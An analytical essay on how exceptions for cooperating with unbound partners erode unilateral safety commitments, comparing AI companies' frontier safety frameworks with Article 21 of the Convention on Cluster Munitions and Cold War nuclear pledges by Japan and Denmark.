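# How interoperability exceptions weaken unilateral AI safety commitments

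## What a unilateral safety commitment is, and what an interoperability exception is

Suppose a state has given up cluster munitions, weapons that scatter many small bombs over a wide area. Its closest ally has not, and wants to use them in a joint operation. The *Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2008) forbids the first state to "assist, encourage or induce anyone" to do what it may not do itself, and an officer who helps plan the ally's strike may be violating that rule. The treaty's negotiators foresaw this problem, so they included Article 21, which permits military cooperation with countries outside the treaty.

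This sort of permission is an interoperability exception. Parties that bind themselves to a safety rule usually must still deal with others that have not, and the exception lets them do so. However, some of the conduct the rule was meant to stop may continue, sometimes with the bound party's help. Governments face the same problem when they restrict exports of sensitive technology but want to keep supplying friendly countries. AI companies that publish limits on the models they will build and release have more recently faced it too.

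### Commitments that bind one side

A unilateral commitment is a restriction that a party accepts even though its partners or rivals have not. A government may renounce a weapon on its own, or a company may announce that it will not release a certain kind of AI model. A commitment can be unilateral even when many parties share it. If twenty companies sign the same pledge, each is still unilaterally bound in relation to any company that has not signed.

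A treaty can act as a unilateral commitment for the same reason. It is reciprocal among its parties, because each state gives up the weapon and gets the same promise from the rest. But a state that joins also limits itself towards an ally that stays outside, and gets nothing in return from that ally. Parties to the cluster munitions treaty undertake "never under any circumstances" to use the weapon or to assist "anyone" in using it, including an ally outside the treaty. Article 19 rules out reservations, the declarations by which a joining state exempts itself from part of a treaty. A government worried about its ally therefore had to get an exception into the common text or find one by interpretation.

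### Frontier safety frameworks

In AI, the most developed commitments of this kind are frontier safety frameworks, published policies in which a company specifies which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023, and eleven companies followed (Williams and Freund, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). They include OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI.

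The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes "if-then commitments" as a key part of these documents. The company starts with a threat model, a plausible way an AI system could lead to a catastrophe, such as a chatbot helping a novice build a biological weapon. It uses the threat model to set a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a model could make that catastrophe possible. It then tests its models, ideally in a way that reveals everything they can do. If a model reaches the threshold, the commitment requires certain safeguards. Some protect the model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, because anyone who copies them has the model. Others limit what users can do with the released product. If the safeguards are not ready, the company delays the release or, in more serious cases, stops development.

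OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two such levels. For biological and chemical risks, a model reaches "High" if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, and OpenAI promises not to deploy it until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. A model reaches "Critical" if, for instance, it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, and OpenAI then also requires safeguards during development.

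Not every framework has all of these parts. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the evaluation group METR, compares twelve frameworks. All twelve include deployment safeguards and eleven include security for model weights, but only nine include capability thresholds. Nine include conditions for halting deployment, and eight include conditions for halting development. Promises to halt, which hurt a company most when its rivals carry on, are thus less common than promises of safeguards or security. The count dates from December 2025, two months before Anthropic dropped its promise to pause.

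California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, now requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI places a similar duty on the companies that sign it. Within those limits, each company still largely decides what its framework contains, including the thresholds and safeguards. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the frameworks had become fuller but still had "weak teeth". Some lacked quantitative thresholds, independent audits or clarity about who decides.

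The history of these documents includes two sets of joint pledges. In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed to eight commitments with the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Under the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* they promised, among other things, to have people attack their systems to find weaknesses (red-teaming) and to protect unreleased model weights. They intended the pledges to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, by Ee and O'Brien, points out that the text did not explain how red-teaming results would affect a decision to release a model. A company could therefore find a serious danger in a model and release it anyway without breaking the red-teaming pledge as worded.

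The Seoul pledge of May 2024 went further. Sixteen companies originally signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), including the large American developers, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics and Zhipu.ai, and four more joined later. They agreed to set thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable, and to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep risks below those thresholds (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*). Taken literally, this obliges a signatory to stop even if a competitor outside the pledge does not.

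### The narrow and the wider sense

In the narrow sense, an interoperability exception is a clause or interpretation that lets the bound party keep working with parties that are not bound. The exception's beneficiary is the unbound partner, which may be an ally in a joint operation, a supplier, a customer, or the cloud company on whose machines an AI developer's model runs. The same text can be interpreted to allow a large exception or a small one. Human Rights Watch (2010) holds that the cluster munitions treaty's ban on assistance continues to apply during joint operations, despite Article 21. A government that read the article more loosely would give itself a wider exception.

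In the wider sense, the term also covers clauses that tie a party's duty to what others in its industry do. The purpose of such a clause is to keep the party from falling behind, so the party need not cooperate with anyone. The White House pledges contained an early, limited form of this. Wang, Huang and colleagues note in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the July 2023 version applied only to models more powerful than the current industry frontier. Whether the pledge covered a model therefore depended on what other companies had already released, and a model that only matched the leaders was not covered. In September the White House changed the point of comparison to each company's own most advanced model.

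A remark about competitors is an exception only if it allows the developer's own duty to shrink when a rival acts in a certain way. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) collects passages in which developers acknowledge that their safety depends on one another. Google DeepMind, for example, expects its framework to reduce risk effectively for society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection", but that sentence by itself does not release DeepMind from any commitment. OpenAI's use of "marginal risk", the risk that one developer adds on top of what other developers' models already pose, is closer to an exception, because it makes the company's assessment of its own model depend on the conduct of others.

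The vocabulary comes from arms control. *Convention on Cluster Munitions*, a note by the International Committee of the Red Cross on the treaty and national legislation, defines interoperability as the ability of armed forces or other state agents to carry out a task or operation jointly. Several countries negotiating the treaty feared that ordinary activities in combined operations would count as forbidden assistance. AI companies rarely use the term in this sense. The nearest phrase in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is "competitor-contingent commitments". To most software engineers, interoperability means that two systems can exchange data.

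Applying the arms-control term to company policies is therefore an analogy, and it might fail in at least two places. A state that wants to leave the cluster munitions treaty must explain its reasons to all the other parties and to the UN Security Council. It must then wait six months or, if it is in an armed conflict when the six months expire, until that conflict ends. An exception is a much easier way to avoid an awkward duty. Anthropic, by contrast, describes its RSP as a "voluntary framework" and a "living document", and it issued nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026. A company that can rewrite its rule at any time has less need of an exception, so one might expect AI policies to change more often by revision than by exemption.

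The other difficulty with the military comparison is who benefits. When a company's duty loosens because a rival has moved ahead, the company itself benefits, and no partner is involved. The military case is much more similar when an AI company depends on a partner that isn't bound by the same commitment, as it does when its models run in someone else's data centre.

### Six questions to ask of any exception

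Exceptions differ enormously in how much they let through, and the label alone does not reveal it. Six questions bring out most of the difference:

1. Who benefits? The clause may name one ally, or it may cover every outsider.
2. Which acts does it allow? Sitting in a shared headquarters is a long way from supplying the forbidden weapon.
3. What triggers it? Some exceptions are standing permissions. Others need an event, such as an emergency or a rival's release of a dangerous model.
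4. Who decides that the conditions hold? Often it is the party that wants to use the exception.
5. How long does it last? An exception without an end date tends to become part of the rule.
6. Who learns of its use? If nobody outside does, the other five answers are hard to check.

The cluster munitions treaty also contains a useful example of an exception separate from its permission for joint operations. Article 3 allows a party to keep or acquire a limited number of the weapons to train people to find, clear and destroy them, or to develop countermeasures. The party may transfer munitions for these purposes only to another party, so the beneficiaries are its own specialists and those of other parties. The allowed acts are retention, acquisition and transfer, and the trigger is their purpose. The quantity may not exceed "the minimum number absolutely necessary". For every year in which it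 relies on the exception, the party must report the planned and actual use, types, quantities and lot numbers to the UN Secretary-General.

The training exception is weaker on two of the questions, because it has no end date and the party itself judges how many weapons are necessary. The drafters set a stricter rule for destroying stockpiles, under which a state that needs more time must ask a meeting of all the parties, which decides by majority vote. Even so, outsiders can track from year to year how many weapons are kept under the training exception. The comparison is somewhat unfair to interoperability exceptions, because keeping weapons for training doesn't involve an ally with its own plans.

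### Vague promises, repeals and breaches

An exception is only one way for a commitment to lose force, and the others call for different remedies. A commitment can also be too vague to make clear what it rules out. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assessed the twelve companies' policies, found commitments so loosely worded that outsiders could hardly predict a company's decisions or tell whether it had kept its word. An exception presupposes a rule definite enough to need one, but a vague phrase such as "where appropriate" may have the same effect as an exception without specifying who benefits or what triggers it.

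A repeal removes or weakens the rule for everyone. Meta did this openly in April 2026, when it changed its measure for high-risk models from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". Such changes are common. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of the frameworks of the seven developers that had issued more than one. Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75 percent) weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Another 173 changes added new commitments. Where developers published an account of their revisions, they failed to clearly identify 70 percent of the weakenings, compared with 52 percent of the strengthenings. The exact percentages should be treated with some caution, because language models did much of the coding and no second person checked it independently. The direction of the results was the same when other models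 repeated the work on a sample.

The law makes it easier for a company to repeal a commitment than for a state. A state leaving the cluster munitions treaty gives notice beforehand. Under California's law, a developer that materially changes its framework has thirty days to publish the new text with a justification. Zhu points out that the justification need not list which commitments changed.

An exception leaves a rule formally in force, but in practice it has the effect of a repeal if nearly every occasion for breaking the rule involves the exempted partner. Whether it does depends on facts outside the text, chiefly how much of the bound party's business goes through that partner.

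A breach is an act that the rule forbids and no exception covers. It can be hard to establish. Wang and colleagues scored sixteen companies on their White House pledges, using documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. They had to turn the eight pledges into thirty yes-or-no indicators because the original wording gave no way to decide whether a company had done enough. The average score was 54 percent overall and 17 percent for the security of model weights, on which eleven companies scored zero. But a zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. The company may have protected its weights without publishing how, and some signatories largely do not develop models.

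An exception changes whether an act counts as a violation. An officer who helps plan an ally's strike either breaks the rule or complies with it, depending on how much the exception for joint operations permits, even though the strike does the same damage. If the exception is broad enough, a party can report full compliance for years while its allies continue the conduct it renounced.

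## Military cooperation with allies outside a ban: the Convention on Cluster Munitions

How much a party to the Convention on Cluster Munitions may help an ally that still uses the weapon depends on two provisions read together. Article 1(1)(c) bans assistance without distinguishing direct from indirect help or setting a minimum amount of help that counts. Article 21 permits joint operations but also imposes duties.

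Paragraph 1 obliges each party to encourage states outside the treaty to join. Paragraph 2 requires each party to tell the governments it cooperates with about its own obligations, promote the treaty's norms, and "make its best efforts to discourage" those states from using cluster munitions. *Staying True to the Ban on Cluster Munitions*, a paper for Human Rights Watch (Docherty, 2009), points out that at least six other weapons treaties ban assistance but none of them contains comparable duties.

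Paragraph 3 contains the exception. "Notwithstanding the provisions of Article 1", and in accordance with international law, parties, their soldiers and their nationals may engage in "military cooperation and operations" with states outside the treaty that might do what it forbids. Paragraph 4 limits this permission. A party still may not develop, produce or acquire cluster munitions, may not "itself" stockpile, transfer or use them, and may not expressly request their use when it has exclusive control over the choice of munition.

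Assistance does not appear in paragraph 4, and neither does encouragement or inducement. Most of the later argument is about what that omission means.

### Who asked for the permission

Negotiators added Article 21 in the last stage of the talks, in Dublin in May 2008. Three months earlier, at a conference in Wellington, twelve states had circulated a discussion paper on interoperability: Australia, Canada, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Sweden, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. According to Docherty, the states that wanted the clause were mainly allies of the United States. They said it would let joint operations go on and would shield soldiers who had helped only by accident from unfair prosecution.

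Argentina, Mexico and Venezuela opposed the article, as did the Cluster Munition Coalition, an alliance of campaign groups that Human Rights Watch helped to found. The critics pointed to the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997, which has an almost identical ban on assistance and no interoperability clause. Its parties had dealt with the problem through national declarations, in which at least 43 of them said they would not help plan or carry out the use of antipersonnel mines in joint operations. The 43 included eleven of the twelve states behind the Wellington paper (all but Finland). In 2003, the United Kingdom specifically ruled out training others to use mines, agreeing to operational plans that permitted them, and providing security or transport for them.

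The allies replied that states outside the treaty were more likely to use cluster munitions than mines. This is a reasonable answer, since a promise not to help an ally lay mines rarely gets in the way of cooperation if the ally hardly ever lays them. But it also means that the exception could permit more conduct the treaty would otherwise forbid, because it covers a weapon the ally is likely to use.

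The United States did not take part in the negotiations, known as the Oslo Process, but tried to influence them. By August 2011 WikiLeaks had published 57 US diplomatic cables, from 24 locations, about US concerns over the process. The Monitor's *Interoperability and the Prohibition on Assistance* (2011), a fact sheet from the research arm of the campaign against cluster munitions, concludes that the cables show how hard the United States worked to shape the outcome on interoperability. The two cables it describes in most detail were written after the text was adopted, so they are better evidence of how the United States wanted its allies to interpret the interoperability clause than of how the clause came to be included.

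In the first, from June 2008, a senior Japanese official apparently told the Americans that Japan could still take part in operations involving US-owned cluster munitions. In the second, from December 2008, the State Department told Afghanistan that it read "military cooperation and operations" to include "all preparations for future military operations", as well as the transit of cluster munitions through a party's territory and their storage and use there. On that reading, American forces could fire the weapon from the soil of a country that had renounced it. The United States is not a party and its view is not binding, but a small ally that wanted to apply a stricter rule would have known what its partner expected.

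### Does the permission suspend the ban on assistance?

Governments that read Article 21(3) broadly rely on the word "notwithstanding". In their view, the paragraph overrides Article 1 during joint operations and only the acts listed in paragraph 4 remain forbidden. Canada stated in June 2011 that paragraph 4 "expressly and fully delineates" what the treaty prohibits in that setting. Dutch ministers told their parliament in 2010 that paragraph 3 prevails over Article 1 as long as a party respects paragraph 4, but added that this did not free a party from the core of the treaty. Docherty reports that some of the states that had pressed for the clause privately told Human Rights Watch that even deliberate assistance was allowed.

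Human Rights Watch takes paragraph 3 to mean only that taking part in a joint operation is not, by itself, assistance. It relies largely on the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which requires states to interpret a treaty in good faith and in light of its object and purpose. The cluster munitions treaty aims to end the suffering the weapon causes "for all time", and an exception for helping allies to use it would work against that aim. Human Rights Watch also reads paragraph 4 as a list of examples. If the list were complete, Docherty argues, a party could help plan a cluster munition attack, guard the stockpile, refuel the trucks and identify the targets, as long as it did not fire the weapons itself.

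Her other main argument relies on paragraph 2, which requires parties to discourage the use of cluster munitions. The article can hardly also permit parties to encourage their use, yet the list of acts that paragraph 4 says are not authorized omits encouragement, just as it omits assistance. On her argument, then, the omission of assistance doesn't show that it is permitted.

On the wording alone, the governments have a better case than Human Rights Watch allows. If paragraph 3 covered only conduct that had never counted as assistance, it would not need to apply "notwithstanding" Article 1. Paragraph 4 would also be puzzling, because it bans requests to use the weapon only when the state has exclusive control over the choice of munition, while Article 1 already forbids inducing anyone to use it, whoever controls the choice. Human Rights Watch can answer that nervous governments wanted reassurance,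 which a clause can provide without changing the rule. That explains "notwithstanding" fairly well, but it explains the limit to exclusive control less convincingly.

But the broad reading is hard to reconcile with paragraph 2 when the help is deliberate. A party that trains an ally's gunners to fire cluster munitions is not making its best efforts to discourage their use. Ireland, which hosted and presided over the negotiations, held in a March 2009 statement that any deliberate assistance would be inconsistent with the duty to discourage use, and that good faith prevents a party from arranging for an ally to do the forbidden act on its behalf. On this reading, help that is unintended, or only remotely connected to the attack, remains protected. This seems to fit the article as a whole best, because it gives paragraph 3 some effect without weakening paragraph 2.

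The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) comes close to the Irish view. Its 2012 note, *Interoperability and National Legislation*, accepts that Article 21 lets cooperation continue even though a party may become associated with an ally's use of the weapon. But it wants states to read the four paragraphs together and construe any exception very narrowly. The note names five acts that it considers inconsistent with the treaty:

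- transporting cluster munitions;
- specifically requesting that others use them;
- ordering their use, as distinct from passing an order down a chain of command;
- allowing others to stockpile them on territory under the party's jurisdiction or control;
- training others to use them.

In 2011, the Monitor counted at least 17 parties and signatories that broadly agreed that the ban on assistance continues during joint operations. It classed eight as ambiguous, including France, the Netherlands and Sweden, and three (Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom) as opposed. Some 108 states had signed the treaty by then, so most had no recorded position. The Cluster Munition Coalition (2024) told a meeting of the parties that a majority of parties and signatories now appeared to agree that the ban continues, while "a small number of states" disagreed, and it was still asking the rest to state their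 positions.

These counts come from campaigners and probably make the strict reading look stronger than it is in practice. The 17 states included the Holy See, Madagascar and Malawi, but the exception matters far more to Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom, which often take part in joint operations.

### The clause in national law

The interpretation in domestic criminal law matters most to an individual soldier. The UK's Cluster Munitions (Prohibitions) Act 2010 makes the treaty's prohibitions criminal offences, but gives an accused person a defence if they show that they acted during an international military operation or cooperation activity, or for the sake of one. When MPs pressed ministers during the bill's passage on whether this was a loophole, the government replied that British troops could not request cluster munitions where they had exclusive control of the choice, but "could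 facilitate operations" in which a partner might use them. This position was much looser than the one Britain had taken on mines seven years earlier.

Earl Turcotte, Canada's chief negotiator in the Oslo Process, resigned in 2011 because he believed the country's draft law would let it "aid and abet" the continued use of cluster munitions. The controversy centred on clause 11 of the bill, which contained the exceptions for military cooperation. A witness at a parliamentary hearing, whose evidence appears on openparliament.ca, accepted that soldiers sometimes need protection but thought the clause was far too broad. The witness said other states had considered the same battlefield problems and had not found such broad exceptions necessary.

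Australia's government was unusually open about what its bill would allow. The Monitor reported in 2011 that, according to the Department of Defence, Australian personnel in a joint operation could help plan an operation that might involve a cluster munition attack, or provide intelligence or logistical support for it. The government defended the exception by noting that the treaty does not prohibit "inadvertent participation" in using the weapon. But few people would call it inadvertent to help plan an operation while knowing that the ally may use cluster munitions.

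New Zealand's exception is much narrower. Under its 2009 act, a member of the armed forces commits no offence "merely by engaging" in operations with the forces of a state outside the treaty. According to the ICRC, more direct and substantial contributions would apparently remain criminal. Ireland's exception is nearly as broad as Britain's, since it lifts the offence of assistance for any act or omission during joint operations. Only the government's later statement limits this to unintended or remote help. Docherty welcomes the statement but calls the law a poor model, because a ministerial explanation lacks the binding force and permanence of legislation.

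Dutch ministers said the Netherlands would attach national reservations, or "caveats", to its participation where the rules of an operation allowed cluster munitions. Members of parliament could inspect these caveats only in confidence, so even if Dutch troops observed a strict limit, the public could not check it.

### Strikes, stockpiles and transit

Suppose a patrol from a state that has joined the treaty comes under fire and radios an ally's aircraft for help without knowing what weapons it carries. Under the legal commentary that the Canadian witness read out, Article 21 should allow the soldiers to call in the strike "even if there is no guarantee" that the ally will not use cluster munitions. They are not criminally liable as long as they have no effective control over the tactical decisions that follow their request.

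The two camps disagree less about this case than one might expect. The ICRC objects to "specifically requesting" the weapon, and Human Rights Watch objects to asking an ally to use it. Neither objection clearly covers a patrol that asks for support without naming a weapon. A fairly narrow exception could therefore cover the urgent battlefield case that governments use to justify theirs. The wide exceptions matter more for planning, storage and transport, where officials have time to think.

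The United States keeps many weapons at bases on allied territory, and Article 3 requires a party to destroy the cluster munitions under its "jurisdiction and control". A host government can argue that it does not control munitions in an American depot. Human Rights Watch replies that the draft sent to the final conference read "jurisdiction or control" and that the change seems to have been a clerical error. It adds that hosting the weapons is prohibited assistance in any case. The British government denied any legal obligation to remove US cluster munitions from its territory, but announced in 2008 that, in keeping with the spirit of the treaty, it would seek their removal within the eight years allowed for destroying stockpiles.

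The transit of weapons has produced the clearest test. Between July 2023 and October 2024, the United States announced at least seven transfers of cluster munitions to Ukraine. ICBL-CMC's *Cluster Munition Monitor 2025* (2025) cites an investigation by the German broadcaster NDR that found some of the artillery shells came from a US Army depot at Miesau, in western Germany. The shells crossed Germany and Poland on their way to Ukraine. Poland has not joined the treaty, but Germany has, and in 2010 Human Rights Watch had listed it as one of two countries whose implementing laws banned transit outright.

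Germany had destroyed 573,700 cluster munitions by 2015, more than any other party. Yet the United States stored cluster munitions in Germany and moved them by land to the war in Ukraine. It is doubtful that Article 21 covers this. German and American troops were not fighting together in Ukraine, so the shipments count as "military cooperation and operations" only if that phrase includes an ally's supply lines. The State Department had claimed that it does in its 2008 message to Afghanistan.

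Bulgaria may face a similar question. Handicap International's *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (2026), a German summary of the latest Monitor, describes a notice that the State Department sent to Congress in August 2026. The notice concerned a planned transfer of almost 50,000 American-made cluster munitions from Türkiye to Ukraine through Turkish, Bulgarian and American private companies. Bulgaria is a party to the convention and had earlier told campaigners that it considered both transit and foreign stockpiling prohibited. Article 21 does not plainly cover commercial intermediaries, although paragraph 3 extends to a party's nationals. The summary also mentions press reports that Greece planned to send cluster munitions to Ukraine through the Czech Republic, another party, but the Monitor could not confirm that the delivery took place.

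### From joint operations to joint statements

Several governments have also used Article 21 to limit the parties' joint statements about the weapon. At their first review conference, in Dubrovnik in 2015, the parties condemned "any use of cluster munitions by any actor". Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and Lithuania (which has since left the treaty) entered reservations. According to Human Rights Watch, Australia complained that the wording did not allow for the cooperation that Article 21 expressly permits, and the United Kingdom feared that it might discourage other states from joining. The annual meetings from 2016 to 2019 then adopted a compromise that condemned, "in conformity with Article 21", any use by any actor. Cuba and Nicaragua had their objection to the added words recorded in a footnote.

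The draft declaration for the second review conference removed the qualifier and condemned use "by any actor under any circumstances". A few parties opposed this in 2021, arguing that it was incompatible with Article 21(3).

Their argument stretches paragraph 3 a long way, because the paragraph concerns what a party's forces may do alongside an ally, and a declaration does not stop them doing it. Human Rights Watch makes this point, and adds that a government that refuses to condemn its allies' use can scarcely be making its best efforts to discourage it. These governments may be refusing out of legal caution. If every party declared all use unacceptable in all circumstances, opponents of the broad reading would cite the declaration in any dispute over paragraph 3. Even so, a permission that its sponsors had justified as protection for soldiers was now weakening the duty in paragraph 2 to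 discourage use.

The issue returned before the third review conference, held in Vientiane in September 2026. In July, the United Kingdom (2026) told a preparatory meeting that new language in one paragraph of the draft review "appears to undermine" Article 21. Its ambassador called the article "integral and essential" and said that some parties might not have joined without it. The conference then condemned any use of cluster munitions by any party under any circumstances, according to remarks by Heng Ratana, the head of Cambodia's mine action centre, in Agence Kampuchea Presse's *Third Review Conference Condemns Cluster Munitions Use* (2026).

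British ministers have also had to defend the clause at home against critics who think it protects soldiers too little. In the House of Lords on 9 June 2025, Lord Godson asked the Foreign Office minister, Lord Collins of Highbury, about the risk of legal challenges to British forces that fight alongside states outside the treaty (Hansard, *cluster munitions convention article 21*, 2025). He cited the Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School study, which concluded that the ban on assistance applies at all times, and asked whether the government was certain that this was wrong.

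Collins, the minister, answered that he was satisfied. He said that British forces had operated effectively with all their allies since the treaty came into force, including in combat, and that giving up the weapon did not "constrain UK military capability". Another peer read out paragraph 3, and Collins agreed with him. When another speaker asked whether Britain had formally urged its closest allies to stop using the weapon, Collins replied "Absolutely; we are committed to it", but Hansard records no example.

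His defence is good evidence that the arrangement works for the British armed forces. It does not settle the legal question, because fifteen years without a successful challenge may mean only that nobody brought a suitable case. Nor does it show whether Britain needs such a broad exception. Human Rights Watch notes that many parties to the Mine Ban Treaty have fought alongside the United States under a comparable ban on assistance with no exception.

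### Stockpiles and use since 2008

The parties themselves have given up cluster munitions, whatever the clause lets them do with allies. The 2025 Monitor reports that 42 of them have destroyed all the stocks they declared, a total of almost 1.5 million cluster munitions containing 179 million submunitions. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions* (2026) finds no confirmed use by any party since the treaty was adopted in May 2008. No party is known to have transferred the weapon since 2010, except for purposes the treaty permits.

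The states that wanted an interoperability clause destroyed most of the cluster munitions recorded in the Monitor's table of completed destruction. Ten of the twelve governments behind the Wellington paper appear in the table, and together account for about 85 percent of the munitions and 90 percent of the submunitions. Of the other two, Australia is not in the table and Finland has not joined the treaty. If the ten would have stayed outside the treaty without Article 21, the clause led to a great deal of disarmament.

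It is hard to know whether the ten states would have joined without the interoperability clause. The ICRC accepts that a limited number of states saw the clause as critical to their support, and the British ambassador's statement in 2026 suggests the same. But governments that want a concession have a strong incentive to say they cannot join without it, and all ten had accepted the Mine Ban Treaty, which has no such clause. Perhaps the most likely outcome is that some would have joined later, or with national declarations like those they made about mines.

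The parties' restraint partly reflects who joined the convention, since states that expected to need cluster munitions had good reason to stay out. Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine all used cluster munitions from mid-2025 to mid-2026, and none of them is a party. The weapons killed or injured at least 1,063 people worldwide in 2025, at least 927 of them in Ukraine.

Article 21(2) was meant to reduce use by countries outside the treaty, and it has had some effect on what governments say. After the first American transfer to Ukraine, the British prime minister said publicly that his country discouraged the use of cluster munitions, and leaders in more than 22 countries expressed concern over the transfers. The United States then announced six more transfers. In December 2025 it voted for the first time against the annual UN resolution supporting the treaty, with Russia as the only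 other opponent. Sarens (2023), writing for Finabel, a European centre for army interoperability, regards Article 21(3) as necessary for NATO to function. She also notes that an ally has less reason to give up the weapon if it can keep both the weapon and its partners.

The most direct harm would come from attacks that parties have helped their allies carry out, but outsiders cannot count these through the treaty because Article 21 does not require parties to report when they rely on it. Parties that use the exception for training must report annually, so its use is much easier to track. The six states that still kept live cluster munitions for training in July 2025 had started with about 1,600 between them and had 120 left. Spain's holding had fallen from 711 to two.

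## National weapons pledges that exempt an ally, and bans that exempt no one

Article 21 of the cluster munitions treaty is at least public, so anyone can argue about it. A government that makes a pledge alone can let an ally disregard it without telling its own parliament, as Japan and Denmark both did during the Cold War. Both had declared policies against nuclear weapons on their territory, and both relied for their defence on the United States, which would neither confirm nor deny where its nuclear weapons were.

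### Japan: ships in port did not count

In December 1967 Prime Minister Eisaku Satō told parliament that Japan would not possess nuclear weapons, produce them or permit their introduction into the country. Only the third of these Three Non-Nuclear Principles restricted the US Navy, whose ships regularly used Japanese ports.

The exception depended on the meaning of "introduction". When the two governments revised their security treaty in 1960, the United States agreed to consult Japan before introducing nuclear weapons, but American officials did not think that a port call by a nuclear-armed ship counted. Ambassador Edwin Reischauer reportedly confirmed this understanding with Foreign Minister Masayoshi Ohira in April 1963, according to The Japan Times' *Secret pacts existed; denials 'dishonest'*. The exception therefore predated Japan's pledge. A foreign ministry memorandum of January 1968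 recorded the American position, and officials used it to brief prime ministers for about two decades. Publicly, Japanese governments kept answering that no American nuclear weapons had entered the country's territory or waters, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified US documents.

Reischauer revealed the secret to a Japanese newspaper in 1981, and declassified American documents later supported him. The denials continued until 2009, when the Liberal Democratic Party was about to lose power after governing for most of the postwar period. Tanaka and Wampler report in *Nuclear Noh Drama* that several former top officials of the foreign ministry came forward before that year's election. The new foreign minister, Katsuya Okada, ordered an inquiry.

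His panel of experts reported on 9 March 2010 that the two governments had "tacitly agreed" that port calls and transit by nuclear-armed ships did not require prior consultation (The Japan Times' *Holes in diplomatic history* (2010)). In the panel's account, Japan never accepted the American interpretation but did not ask the United States to correct it. CBS News reported that the panel also found both sides had agreed not to press the matter too far.

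The Japanese Communist Party (2010) objected that this was too kind to the old governments. The party argued that if Reischauer and Ohira had reached a full understanding in 1963, the arrangement was a secret pact, not a difference of interpretation. The distinction matters less for the pledge than for judging who lied, because the ships could enter in either case.

Nobody knows how often they did so with nuclear weapons aboard. Okada would say only that it was possible before 1991, when the United States stopped carrying such weapons on its ships in normal times. The panel also found many key documents missing from the Japanese records. Kazuhiko Togo, a former head of the ministry's treaties bureau, testified that he had put 58 documents on the agreement into five red file boxes and handed them to his successor. Kyodo News' *Panel confirms Japan-U.S. secret pacts, leads to gov't policy shift*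 (2010) mentions a media report of an internal order to dispose of some of the missing documents.

After the inquiry, a Yomiuri Shimbun editorial, quoted in IDSA's *Japan unveils existence of a secret nuke pact with the US*, urged the government to consider officially exempting port calls and transit from the third principle, so that the American deterrent could work for Japan. Okada did not change the principle, but told parliament that in a grave emergency the government of the day would have to decide whether to let a nuclear-armed ship in.

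Japan is again debating the third of its non-nuclear principles, which bars nuclear weapons from entering the country. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi, who argued for revising that principle before she took office, told parliament in October 2026 that her government still upheld all three but that there was "still room for discussion" about how new security documents would word them (Xinhua's *Takaichi may revise wording on Japan's three non-nuclear principles* (2026), citing the newspaper Nikkei). By November the government was weighing whether to admit nuclear-armed American warships, according to The Korea Daily's *Japan nuclear policy* (2026). Nippon.com's *Japan Mulls Allowing Nuclear Weapons Entry in Emergencies* (2026) describes an exception limited to emergencies. Such an exception would probably be narrower than the old secret one, which did not require an emergency, and voters could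 accept or reject it because it would be public.

### Denmark: a prime minister who had no comment

Denmark's government announced in 1957 that it would not accept nuclear weapons on Danish soil under the conditions at the time. Greenland had been an equal part of the kingdom since 1953, and the United States ran a large air base there, at Thule.

In November 1957 the American ambassador, Val Peterson, asked Prime Minister H. C. Hansen whether Denmark would want to know if the United States stored nuclear weapons in Greenland. Hansen replied in a short, informal and highly secret note that the ambassador had not proposed a concrete plan and that he had no comment. The United States took this as consent. Hansen seems to have told almost nobody in his government.

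Hansen's note was broader than the Japanese understanding, which concerned ships in transit. It set no limit on the type or number of weapons or the length of their stay, and it did not require the Americans to report anything. They kept nuclear bombs at Thule for some months in 1958 and nuclear warheads for air-defence missiles there from 1959 to 1965. During the 1960s, bombers on airborne alert also carried nuclear weapons over Greenland.

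On 21 January 1968 one of these aircraft, a B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs, caught fire and crashed on the sea ice near the base. The bombs' conventional explosives detonated and scattered plutonium. Denmark was two days from a general election. The prime minister, Jens Otto Krag, declared that the nuclear ban covered Greenland and its airspace, and in the spring the two governments agreed that the United States would not store nuclear weapons in Greenland or fly them over it without Danish consent.

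The crash exposed the flights, but Hansen's note stayed secret until 1995, when it came out during a renewed dispute over the Danish workers who had cleaned up the site. The United States did not tell Copenhagen until then about the weapons it had stored on the ground. The Danish government commissioned an inquiry from the Danish Institute of International Affairs, which published the history in 1997. Krag's successors had spent decades defending a policy whose largest exception they may not have known about. For Greenland, the exception came close to repealing the policy, since the United States was the only country likely to bring nuclear weapons there.

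### The United States: landmines for Korea, then for Ukraine

In 2014, under President Obama, the United States pledged not to use antipersonnel mines, which explode when a person steps on or near them, anywhere except the Korean Peninsula. The policy stated this exception openly from the start. It was made for one ally, South Korea, because the mines were meant to help defend its border with the North.

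The Korean exception is also why the United States made a national pledge instead of joining a treaty. President Clinton had championed a treaty against landmines in the 1990s, but at the final negotiations in Oslo in 1997 the other governments refused to exempt Korea, and the United States did not sign. That left it free to write the exception into its own policy, which any later president could change.

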